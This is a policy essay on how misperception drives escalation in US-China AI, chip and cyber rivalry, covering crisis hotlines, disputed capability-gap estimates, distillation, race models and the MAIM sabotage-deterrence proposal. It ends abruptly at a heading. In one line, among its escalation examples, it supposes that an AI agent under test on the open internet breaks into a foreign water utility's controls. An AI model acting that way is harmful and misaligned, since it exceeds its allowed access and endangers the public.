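# Misperception and Escalation in the US-China Digital Technology Rivalry, and the Channels for Managing It

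## The rivalry, and how misperception leads to escalation

The United States and China compete over nearly every part of digital technology, including AI models, the chips that train and run them, the data that goes into them, and the networks that connect everything. A handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They need very large numbers of advanced chips, and Washington limits which ones Chinese buyers may have. Both governments also regulate where companies may keep and send data, and both break into foreign computer networks to spy. Trade took most of the headlines when presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in its *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) that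 the meeting had shown little progress on AI, cyber operations, export controls or digital sovereignty (a state's control over the data and networks on its own territory).

The civilian and military parts of this contest are hard to separate. The same processor can train a customer-service chatbot or a program that picks targets out of satellite images. A model that finds flaws in software helps both engineers who want to fix them and intruders who want to exploit them, and the work is much the same until the last step. Armed forces also rent commercial cloud computing and send messages over commercial cables. Nuclear arms control was easier in this respect, because a missile silo has no civilian use and satellites can photograph it. Trade restrictions aimed at a country's military therefore also affect its economy, and its civilian progress in AI looks from outside like military progress.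 US AI labs are private companies with mostly civilian customers, yet in November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called their technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Jervis and the security dilemma

The standard account of how states misread each other comes from *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis. A misperception here is a wrong belief about another state's capabilities, intentions or likely response. Jervis argued that such errors follow patterns. Officials fit new information to what they already believe. They see more planning and central control in a foreign government than it really has. They also assume their own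 good intentions are obvious, so when the other side reacts with alarm, they suspect it is pretending. These patterns apply readily to computer intrusions. An American investigator who finds a Chinese contractor inside a company's network may believe that the leadership in Beijing ordered the intrusion, when the contractor was only looking for something to sell.

Errors like these do more damage when states already have reason to fear each other. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) analyses a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less secure, and the second state responds in kind. No higher authority can enforce promises between them, so neither can safely take the other's word.

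A small calculation shows how belief alone can tip the outcome. Take a government that must choose between restraint and building up its offensive cyber forces, and give the outcomes some invented values: 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it builds alone, 2 if both build, and 0 if it holds back while the rival builds. Mutual restraint is the best result for it. But let *p* be the chance, in its own estimate, that the rival will hold back. Restraint is then worth 4*p* and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better bet only if *p* is above two-thirds. A government that puts *p* at 70% holds back. If one ambiguous intelligence report lowers the estimate to 60%, it builds, although nobody's aims have changed. Now make it worse to be caught unprepared, at −4 instead of 0, and the threshold climbs to six-sevenths, or about 86%. That fits Jervis's point that states cooperate more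 readily when being exploited would cost them little. (Strictly, this game is a stag hunt, in which cooperation is best for everyone but risky for whoever tries it alone. The article's abstract refers to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. The stag hunt shows the role of belief more cleanly.)

Technology also matters. Jervis asked whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether an observer can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. If attack has the advantage and the preparations look alike, even governments that want only safety will arm against each other. They can make themselves safe without alarming anyone if defence has the advantage and the preparations look different. In computer networks, the two are hard to tell apart, because the access an agency gains to watch a rival's hackers could also be used to disable the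 rival's systems. Scholars disagree about whether attackers have the advantage there.

Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Secret access to the other side's network weakens crisis stability because a routine software update can end that access at any time. A government that expects a fight therefore has some reason to use its access before losing it.

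### Threats that provoke and concessions that invite pressure

Jervis compared two explanations of war, each involving a different mistake. In the spiral model, threats provoke conflict between two states that mainly want security. Each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression and responds with precautions of its own, until the hostility is real. In the deterrence model, concessions invite pressure from a state that wants more than security and is watching for weakness. Its opponent gives way in the hope of satisfying it, but the state concludes that it can push further. People usually illustrate the spiral with the outbreak of the First World War in 1914, and the failure of deterrence with the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia.

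The trouble is that the remedy for one makes the other worse. Against a frightened rival the sensible policy is reassurance: explain what a measure is for, keep it narrow, offer some restraint first. Against an ambitious rival the same gestures look like an opening, and the sensible policy is firmness. Suppose Beijing is building up its AI industry because it fears dependence on American suppliers. Another US restriction confirms the fear and speeds up the building. If Beijing is after military dominance, lifting the restriction helps it along. (There are also cases where either approach would work, and cases where neither would.)

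A government cannot easily tell whether its rival is frightened or ambitious, because both kinds of state do many of the same things, such as buying chips, training models and getting into each other's networks. A rival's claim to be afraid is weak evidence, since an aggressor would say the same. Trying a policy and watching the result also settles little. If Washington gets tougher and Beijing turns more hostile, one adviser will conclude that the threat provoked Beijing and another that the threat was too weak, and the facts fit both. A state can try to reveal its motives through gestures of goodwill that an aggressor would not risk making, but *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) argues that states can do this safely only under narrow conditions. Offensive and defensive forces have to be distinguishable, and neither attack nor defence can have the advantage. Cyber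 forces fail to meet at least the first condition.

Governments mix the two approaches, sometimes within a week. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November 2026, and on 19 November Trump met Xi in Shenzhen for talks that both leaders described warmly. Officials in Beijing could see this as a deliberate combination of pressure and reassurance, but it may also have been two departments pursuing different policies. AsiaOne reported that Bessent had voiced differences with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions and was now playing them down. Jervis's warning against seeing too much central planning in a foreign government applies in both capitals.

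One reason not to overstate the role of misperception in the rivalry is that a spiral can develop without anyone being wrong. Charles Glaser's 1997 article *The Security Dilemma Revisited* presents the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, so that states seeking only security can fuel competition between them even when they reason well. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* similarly separates spirals that come from the security dilemma, in which a state knowingly protects itself at another's expense, from types that have other causes and need other solutions. Better information would do less to ease a security-dilemma spiral than one that rests on a mistake.

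The other reason is that Jervis himself came to argue that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War, as Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. If the theory's author did not think it explained that rivalry, it may not explain this one either. The United States and China have real conflicts of interest, Taiwan above all, and perfect knowledge of each other would not remove them. The more modest claim worth testing is that misperception makes a real rivalry more dangerous than it has to be and can start a crisis that neither government wanted.

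### Three ways to escalate and three ways to be wrong

Conflicts can worsen on purpose, by misjudgement or by accident, and a digital example of each makes the difference plain.

- **Deliberate escalation** is a conflict that worsens because a government means it to. In a standoff at sea, one side shuts down the computers of the other's largest port to show that it is serious.
- **Inadvertent escalation** is a conflict that worsens because one side's deliberate act crosses a line it did not know the other had drawn. A government orders its cloud companies to cut off a rival's firms as a trade sanction, unaware that the rival's hospitals run on those services and that its leaders will treat the cut-off as an attack.
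- **Accidental escalation** is a conflict that worsens because of an act no government ordered, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised operation. An AI agent that a company is testing on the open internet gets into the controls of a foreign water utility.

These can look the same to the affected government for hours or days. It has to work out what happened before it can choose a response, and it can get different things wrong.

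A government can misjudge its rival's *capability*, such as how good its models, chips or hackers are. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. That would give Washington time if true, but if he is wrong, Washington may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Overestimating a rival is also dangerous because it encourages a rush to deploy systems before they are ready.

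An error about *intent* is a mistake about the purpose of a known act. Investigators may be certain that a foreign government is inside a power company's network but not know whether it is there to read documents or to gain the ability to cut off power.

The remaining error is for a government to misjudge the reliability of its own systems and so mistake a breakdown for an attack. Outages in the United States raised fears of a cyberattack in November 2026. A nationwide halt to flights on 13 November disrupted 17 air-traffic centres and cancelled about 12,462 flights, according to the aviation regulator's figures in EconoTimes' *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (2026). Other systems failed around the same time, and ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) described an administration still trying to calm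 the public on 18 November. That day, security officials told a House committee that routine maintenance and patching had caused the disruptions, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*. Trump landed in China the same day. Relations were friendly, and officials had several days to investigate. During a confrontation over Taiwan, they might have had an hour, and people would have been much less willing to accept a faulty patch as the explanation.

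The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) divide the subject slightly differently. They separate mistrust, which is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, from misperception in a narrower sense, which is imperfect observation of what the adversary did. They add misunderstanding, which concerns what each side thinks the other thinks. This third idea matters a good deal for what communication can achieve.

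### What a crisis channel can and cannot do

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2025), a later version of that work, concludes that public misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation while private ones lead to conflict traps. A misperception is private, roughly, when the misread side does not know how the other read it. That side then sees the other's response as unprovoked hostility and retaliates, which seems to confirm the original mistake. It is very uncertain whether this result applies to real governments. If it does, avoiding a conflict trap depends in large part on whether each side can find out what the other believes has just happened.

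A crisis channel is a standing line of communication between governments. It is one of the confidence-building measures, which are agreed practices such as notifications and hotlines that make each side's conduct easier to interpret. A government can use the channel to explain that a piece of malicious code escaped from a test and how to stop it. It can also signal restraint, for instance by telling the other side that an operation is over or that forces on the move are part of an exercise. A leader waiting for an answer can cite the wait as a reason to hold off when advisers urge retaliation, which gives investigators more time.

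A hotline also has clear limits. It cannot make a message believable, because a guilty government would deny an attack in the same words as an innocent one. It does not settle attribution (who carried out a cyber operation and on whose behalf). It is useless if nobody answers, or if the person who answers has no authority to speak. Some facts are also too sensitive to share, because a government that proves it knows what is happening inside a network may reveal how it knows and lose its access. When escalation is deliberate, there may be no misunderstanding to correct. A hotline is therefore most useful for accidental and inadvertent escalation, and for breakdowns that look like attacks. Errors about capability are better addressed through slower, regular contact than through an emergency call. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for such contact, which it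 calls "a habit of talking".

Diplomats classify these talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, who tend to stay close to their instructions because they can commit their governments. Track 2 talks are between private experts, such as academics, retired officers or company researchers, who can speak freely and try out ideas but cannot commit their governments. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. The officials often attend in a personal capacity, so that a government can hear a proposal without having to answer it.

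In early December 2026, Track 1 contact was frequent between the presidents but limited at lower levels. Trump and Xi had met three times that year and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, with a trade truce running until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Military hotlines existed from earlier years. Officials held a first AI dialogue in September as part of the trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported, and later that month the governments agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. As of mid-November, they had not said publicly who would staff that channel or what would follow an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. By early December,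 public reports had not made clear whether the next exchange, due in November, had taken place. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The Chinese account, in China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions.

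## Misjudging how fast the other side's AI is advancing

In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested V4 Pro, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own test results put the model level with American models only two months old. Neither organisation had to cheat to get its answer. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI had fixed its list beforehand and included questions that were not public. (CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip export rules, so officials in Beijing have a reason to doubt its figures too.)

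A government that believes it leads in AI by eight months may feel able to spend two months on safety testing, but it probably won't if it believes it leads by only two.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI models, stop being useful for comparing good models once they all score near the top. On one set of competition mathematics, CAISI scored both V4 Pro and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 at 96%, which on its own would suggest that China had caught up. On harder tests, V4 Pro scored far lower than GPT-5.5, with 44% against 78% at translating programs from one programming language to another and 32% against 71% on hacking challenges.

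Companies also have unreleased models. A 2026 forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the gap at under two months, excluding Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. A commenter replied that Anthropic already had Mythos in-house in February, and that this alone put the true gap at about six months. A defence ministry has to worry about the best model in existence, not just the best public one, which matters most to ordinary customers.

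The computing power used to train a model is another guide to its capability, but outsiders often have to guess at it. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database that estimates how many operations went into training each model. It is confident in its estimate of about 3.4 trillion trillion for DeepSeek's V3, but calls its estimate of 66 trillion trillion for GPT-5 speculative. It has no estimate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On this measure, the public record is better for DeepSeek than for the leading American labs.

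That is partly because many Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But a download doesn't reveal the training data, the failed experiments or whatever the company has kept back. In 2025 Alibaba released one of its large Qwen models for download but offered the bigger Qwen3-Max only as an online service. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that Qwen3-Max took about three times as much computation to train.

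### Estimates of the gap in models and chips

CAISI borrowed its method from school testing. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the logarithm of the odds that the model solves the task is θ − δ. Researchers fit these values to thousands of results and convert them to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the time a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI finds the date when American models first reached the Chinese model's level. The same gap in points therefore equals fewer months when American models are improving faster.

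Other estimates use different measures. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index. The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at the hacking skills of open-weight models, according to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) both compare performance in percentages. Two more estimates are analysts' judgements made after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, one in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* and the other by Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The newest figure comes from Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), which uses the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

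| Period | Source | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Most of 2025 | UK institute, in Clark | Hacking, open-weight models | 6 to 10 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| First half of 2026 | UK institute, in Clark | Hacking, open-weight models | 4 to 7 months |
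| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | Performance scores | 6% |
| July 2026 | Interconnects | Judgement after Kimi K3 | 3 to 5 months |
| July 2026 | McGuire, for the Council on Foreign Relations | Judgement after Kimi K3 | 6 to 8 months |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Performance scores | About 3% |
| 8 December 2026 | Huxiu | Artificial Analysis index | 18 points, 47 against 65 |

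The last two rows are only two months apart. In October the Chinese state press reported that the gap was the smallest on record. In December Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, reported that the best Chinese model scored more than a quarter below the leader. Some of the change was real. Huxiu says the best American score rose by seven points in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score rose by one. But Artificial Analysis had also changed its index to give more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that models carry out alone, where Chinese models are weaker.

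Kimi K3 divided observers in a similar way. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the American lead gone after Kimi beat the best US models in a test of website coding. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 12 of Moonshot's 35 published benchmarks on which Kimi outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported much weaker results. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models. Given 41 known flaws in browser software, it never took full control of a program, while the strongest models did so about 20 times. These tests were few, and the government researchers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their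 full ability. Still, the size of the gap may depend on the skill being measured, and Kimi could be close to the frontier in building websites and well behind in breaking into networks.

Estimates for chips vary even more. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said China was about two years behind in chip design. The same month a Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) calculated from Huawei's published plans that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be about 17 times as powerful by 2027. In November 2026 Bessent put the lag at "many years", citing "a paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200 chip while Chinese firms built their own, AsiaOne reported.

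Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Huawei can make up for weak chips by wiring more of them together, though this uses a lot of electricity, so a comparison of single chips overstates its disadvantage. Total output is a better measure of how much AI a country can train, and on that measure China looks worse. Both measures leave out the American chips that Chinese labs also train on, so even an accurate count of Huawei's production would not show Washington what those labs are using. McGuire cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned US chips in Thailand.

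### DeepSeek's surprise and the distillation dispute

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Its performance was close to that of OpenAI's best public reasoning model. A month earlier, the company had reported that the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million in chip time, excluding research, staff and earlier experiments. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and many people called the release a Sputnik moment, according to Just Security.

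Some observers concluded that export controls had failed, or had even helped China by forcing its engineers to be frugal. Others concluded that the controls were working and should be tighter. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that training costs fall every year anyway, and that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older at roughly the cost one should expect. He argued that chip supply was still the main limit on Chinese labs. Both camps could reconcile nearly any fact about R1 with their position, and officials and analysts fitted the news to what they already believed, as Jervis would have predicted.

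The argument then moved to how DeepSeek and its rivals had done it. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. In the original 2015 technique, the smaller "student" learned to match the probabilities its "teacher" gave to every possible answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that the word is now mostly used more loosely, for sending a model questions over the internet and using the replies as training text. Anyone with an account can do this. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Shanghai university team that selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the results to improve one of Alibaba's models.

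In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of doing this on a huge scale, with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic argued that people had misread rapid Chinese progress as proof that export controls don't work, when the progress depended in large part on American models. That would make DeepSeek's reception a straightforward misperception. Anthropic is hardly neutral, though, since it competes with these labs and supports the controls. Its own figures also fit DeepSeek awkwardly. It counted some 13 million exchanges for MiniMax and 3.4 million for Moonshot, but only about 150,000 for DeepSeek, under 1% of the total. (OpenAI made a separate complaint about DeepSeek to Congress.)

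*China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that three US agencies took up the charge in September, accusing six Chinese firms of industrial-scale distillation. China's commerce ministry answered that distillation is a normal technique and that American companies use it on Chinese models too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). US and Chinese officials had discussed the practice in Chengdu that July, when the Chinese side said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific.

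Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped narrow the gap. AsiaOne reported that a US official told Reuters Washington considers it the main reason, while two people who know the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that it gives a new model a useful start but is far from the main driver, and that Chinese labs would not suffer massively without it.

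Late 2026 offered something like a test of distillation's importance, because American companies had become better at blocking it. The Chinese lab Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because of those safeguards, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is some evidence that distillation matters a good deal, but large models are often late, and Washington tightened chip access the same month. Z.AI also released a smaller model that week and said it matched much larger ones. If Chinese progress stays slow through 2027, it will be difficult to separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the chip restrictions. If progress recovers, the official view in Washington will look wrong.

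### Whether Beijing is racing for superintelligence

Depending on its aims, a state two years behind in AI could be more dangerous than one two months behind. Americans who argue for faster AI development often assume that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

China's public plans are mostly about using AI. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 called for AI devices and agents to reach over 70% adoption by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, with factories, hospitals and public services among the targets. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for manufacturing. Zhou (2026) wrote in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* that the industry's main question at Beijing's robot conference in August 2026 was whether AI "works and delivers value". The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh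 found little evidence in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that Beijing was racing to build superintelligence.

Some evidence suggests that China's aims go beyond adoption. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that his goal is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke in 2025 of building superintelligence. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University have argued that work in Wuhan on AI that learns by acting in the physical world is a Chinese route to general intelligence, which observers focused on chatbots overlook. A secret programme would not appear in a policy on factory robots. China may also emphasise adoption because it lacks the chips to do more, and its aims could change if its supply improves. On balance, the public evidence suggests that adoption is the state's priority and that some companies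 are aiming higher, but it is a much weaker guide to their aims in 2028.

China takes a darker view of American aims. The commerce ministry's September statement accused Washington of pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly". American documents give the accusation some support. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and in November 2024 a congressional commission had urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach general AI first. The Trump administration has since started using "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so a Chinese official who reads the phrase in an American text could easily mistake a remark about ordinary software for a statement of intent.

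Chinese commentators also study how American labs use AI to speed up their own research. Huxiu reported that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its Claude models had risen from under 1% to 26%. It put the American side's computing power at the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's. A reader in Beijing could conclude that the gap will widen by itself and that there is little time to respond.

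### The missile gap

The United States has been badly wrong about a rival's technology before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, US intelligence predicted that Moscow could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the "missile gap". By September 1961, satellite photographs had brought the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States was ahead.

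Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. AI companies also have reason to exaggerate, since flattering benchmark results attract customers and investors. American labs and officials can also benefit when China looks strong, because that helps them argue for subsidies, looser rules or tighter export controls.

The comparison needs care for two reasons. Satellites could settle the missile question because launchers are large, visible objects, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what the models inside can do. An accurate estimate can also frighten the side that turns out to be behind. In October 1961 a US official announced publicly that America was far ahead, and many historians count the exposure of Soviet weakness among Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba a year later.

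### When better information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple model to show how knowledge can do harm even when nobody is bluffing. In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the one with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

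In one example, two teams are at full enmity, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. Team A has a capability of 1.2 and Team B has 1.0.

- **Neither team knows any capability, including its own.** Both choose full safety. Cutting a corner would raise a team's chance of winning, but only by enough to cancel the added risk of disaster. A wins, and the chance of disaster is zero.
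- **Each team knows only its own capability.** The best choice is a safety level of half one's capability, so A picks 0.6 and B picks 0.5. A wins by 0.6 to 0.5, with a 40% chance of disaster.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** B will undercut any safety level that gives it a chance to win, so A can afford only as much safety as its lead, which is 0.2. A wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

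Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the chance of disaster is zero when neither side knows any capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and about 42% when each also knows its rival's. The first case is unrealistic because governments know something about their own labs, so the fair comparison is between 33% and 42%. Knowing the rival's capability does not always increase the danger. If A has a capability of 1.9 and B has 0.7, A can see that it will win even with full precautions, and the chance of disaster falls to zero. If A knew only its own capability, it would choose a precaution level of 0.95 and leave a 5% chance of disaster.

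Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager developed this point in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In the earlier model the slightest lead guarantees victory, whereas in theirs a lead only improves the odds, and does so more in more decisive races. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Disclosure helps when the competitors discover that they are far apart, because the leader can relax and the laggard has little to gain by taking risks, but it hurts when they discover that they are close.

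Applied to 2026, these models suggest that an official finding that China is eight months behind may make the race safer, and a headline saying the lead has vanished may make it more dangerous, regardless of which is true. But the models assume that teams weigh the odds correctly, and real governments can be sure of something false. An American lab that wrongly believes the race is close will take the same safety shortcuts as one that is actually in a close race. Correcting an exaggerated estimate of a rival should therefore make the race safer, while confirming that the race is close may not. Governments could also share methods that make AI safer without making it slower, which would let labs be careful without losing as much ground and without revealing who is ahead.

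### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, expect that no great power would let a rival reach superintelligence alone, because the rival might dominate everyone else or lose control of the AI and endanger them. A state that saw such a bid coming would sabotage it. It could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, and bomb them as a last resort. Knowing this should deter every state from trying. The three call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argue that it already roughly describes the situation. To keep it stable, they want states to make the steps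 of escalation clear, build data centres away from cities and allow some transparency.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on perception at every step. A state watching its rival must notice a bid for dominance and tell it apart from ordinary commercial training. The rival must believe that others would notice its bid and could sabotage it. If a training run fails, its owners have to work out whether someone attacked it or the software broke.

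It is hard to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary training project. Suppose that one large training project in 50 is a real bid, and that an intelligence agency recognises 90% of real bids and raises a false alarm over 5% of the other projects. (These numbers are invented, and generous to the agency.) Out of 1,000 projects, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 49. Nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false, and a government that acted on each of them would mostly be attacking companies doing ordinary work.

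Jason Ross Arnold made this kind of objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argued that states would have to judge progress by signs such as chips and data centres, and that DeepSeek had shown how poorly these can predict capability. States could miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a US think tank, doubted the nuclear comparison itself. They questioned whether sabotage could stop a determined state for long, and warned that the threat of it might encourage early attacks.

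Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfectly clear lines, and that AI companies guard their secrets so badly that foreign intelligence services can probably see a good deal of their work. Nuclear powers did live with vague thresholds for decades, and a spy inside a lab would learn more than any benchmark could show. But the second point makes stability depend on poor security, which labs have strong reasons to fix. As they do, rivals will know less about their progress, which may make those rivals more fearful. A lab that finds a spy in its training cluster will also have trouble telling espionage from preparation for sabotage.

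## Misreading the purpose of chip controls and other trade restrictions

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes American export controls, began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it planned to refuse most applications. A chip needed a licence if its computing score (trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. According to the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the rule also covered computers containing such chips. Other provisions restricted chipmaking equipment and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

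The official reason for the chip controls was military, and the Bureau of Industry and Security later described the targets as advanced chips "critical for military advantage". But three weeks before the rule came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Xi told political delegates in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China.

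### How a narrow rule comes to look like containment

A Chinese official could believe the military explanation and still conclude that the rule would hold the whole country back, because carmakers and hospitals use the same chips as the army. The equipment controls go further, because they affect what Chinese factories will be able to make years from now. Even an American law firm's summary on JD Supra described the rule as "squarely directed at restricting the sourcing, production and development of Chinese semiconductors". In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that new rules were meant to "impair the capability" to produce advanced chips.

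The controls also expanded through revisions to earlier rules. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia released the A800, which computed as fast as the chip it replaced but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, slow enough to fall just outside the rule. In October 2023 the Bureau removed the data-exchange threshold, which brought the A800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20 for Chinese customers. Officials in Washington see each new rule as closing a gap in the last one, but in Beijing the same rules look like a plan to tighten the controls every year.

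Easing the controls has also aroused suspicion. The Trump administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, reversed itself in July, and in August agreed to allow sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the US wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. That December, Trump agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, describe the charge on those sales as a 25% tariff, and report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had persuaded Trump and Lutnick that sales would keep China dependent and slow its own chip industry. A Chinese planner could therefore suspect American motives whether the US refused sales or allowed them.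 The payments also weakened the security argument for the controls, because giving the US government a share of the revenue doesn't make a chip less dangerous in Chinese hands.

### Civil-military fusion

Americans are similarly suspicious of China. Its policy of civil-military fusion encourages companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and has chaired a commission on it since 2017. During Trump's first term, the State Department described it as an aggressive drive to build the world's most advanced military, partly with stolen foreign technology. If that is right, no Chinese customer is purely civilian, and a control aimed only at military buyers can't work.

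Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that Washington was treating an ambition as an accomplished fact. China adopted military-civil fusion partly because its state defence industry was closed and inefficient, and its planners had studied the Pentagon's ties to American companies. Later evidence gives the American worry more support. Georgetown University researchers examined Chinese military AI contracts from 2023 and 2024 and found private firms and civilian universities among the suppliers, although the old state defence groups still led. Fusion seems to be real at some firms but little more than a slogan at others. A US licensing officer usually can't tell which kind of firm is applying, so the officer's safe choice is to refuse.

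### Why bottlenecks invite retaliation

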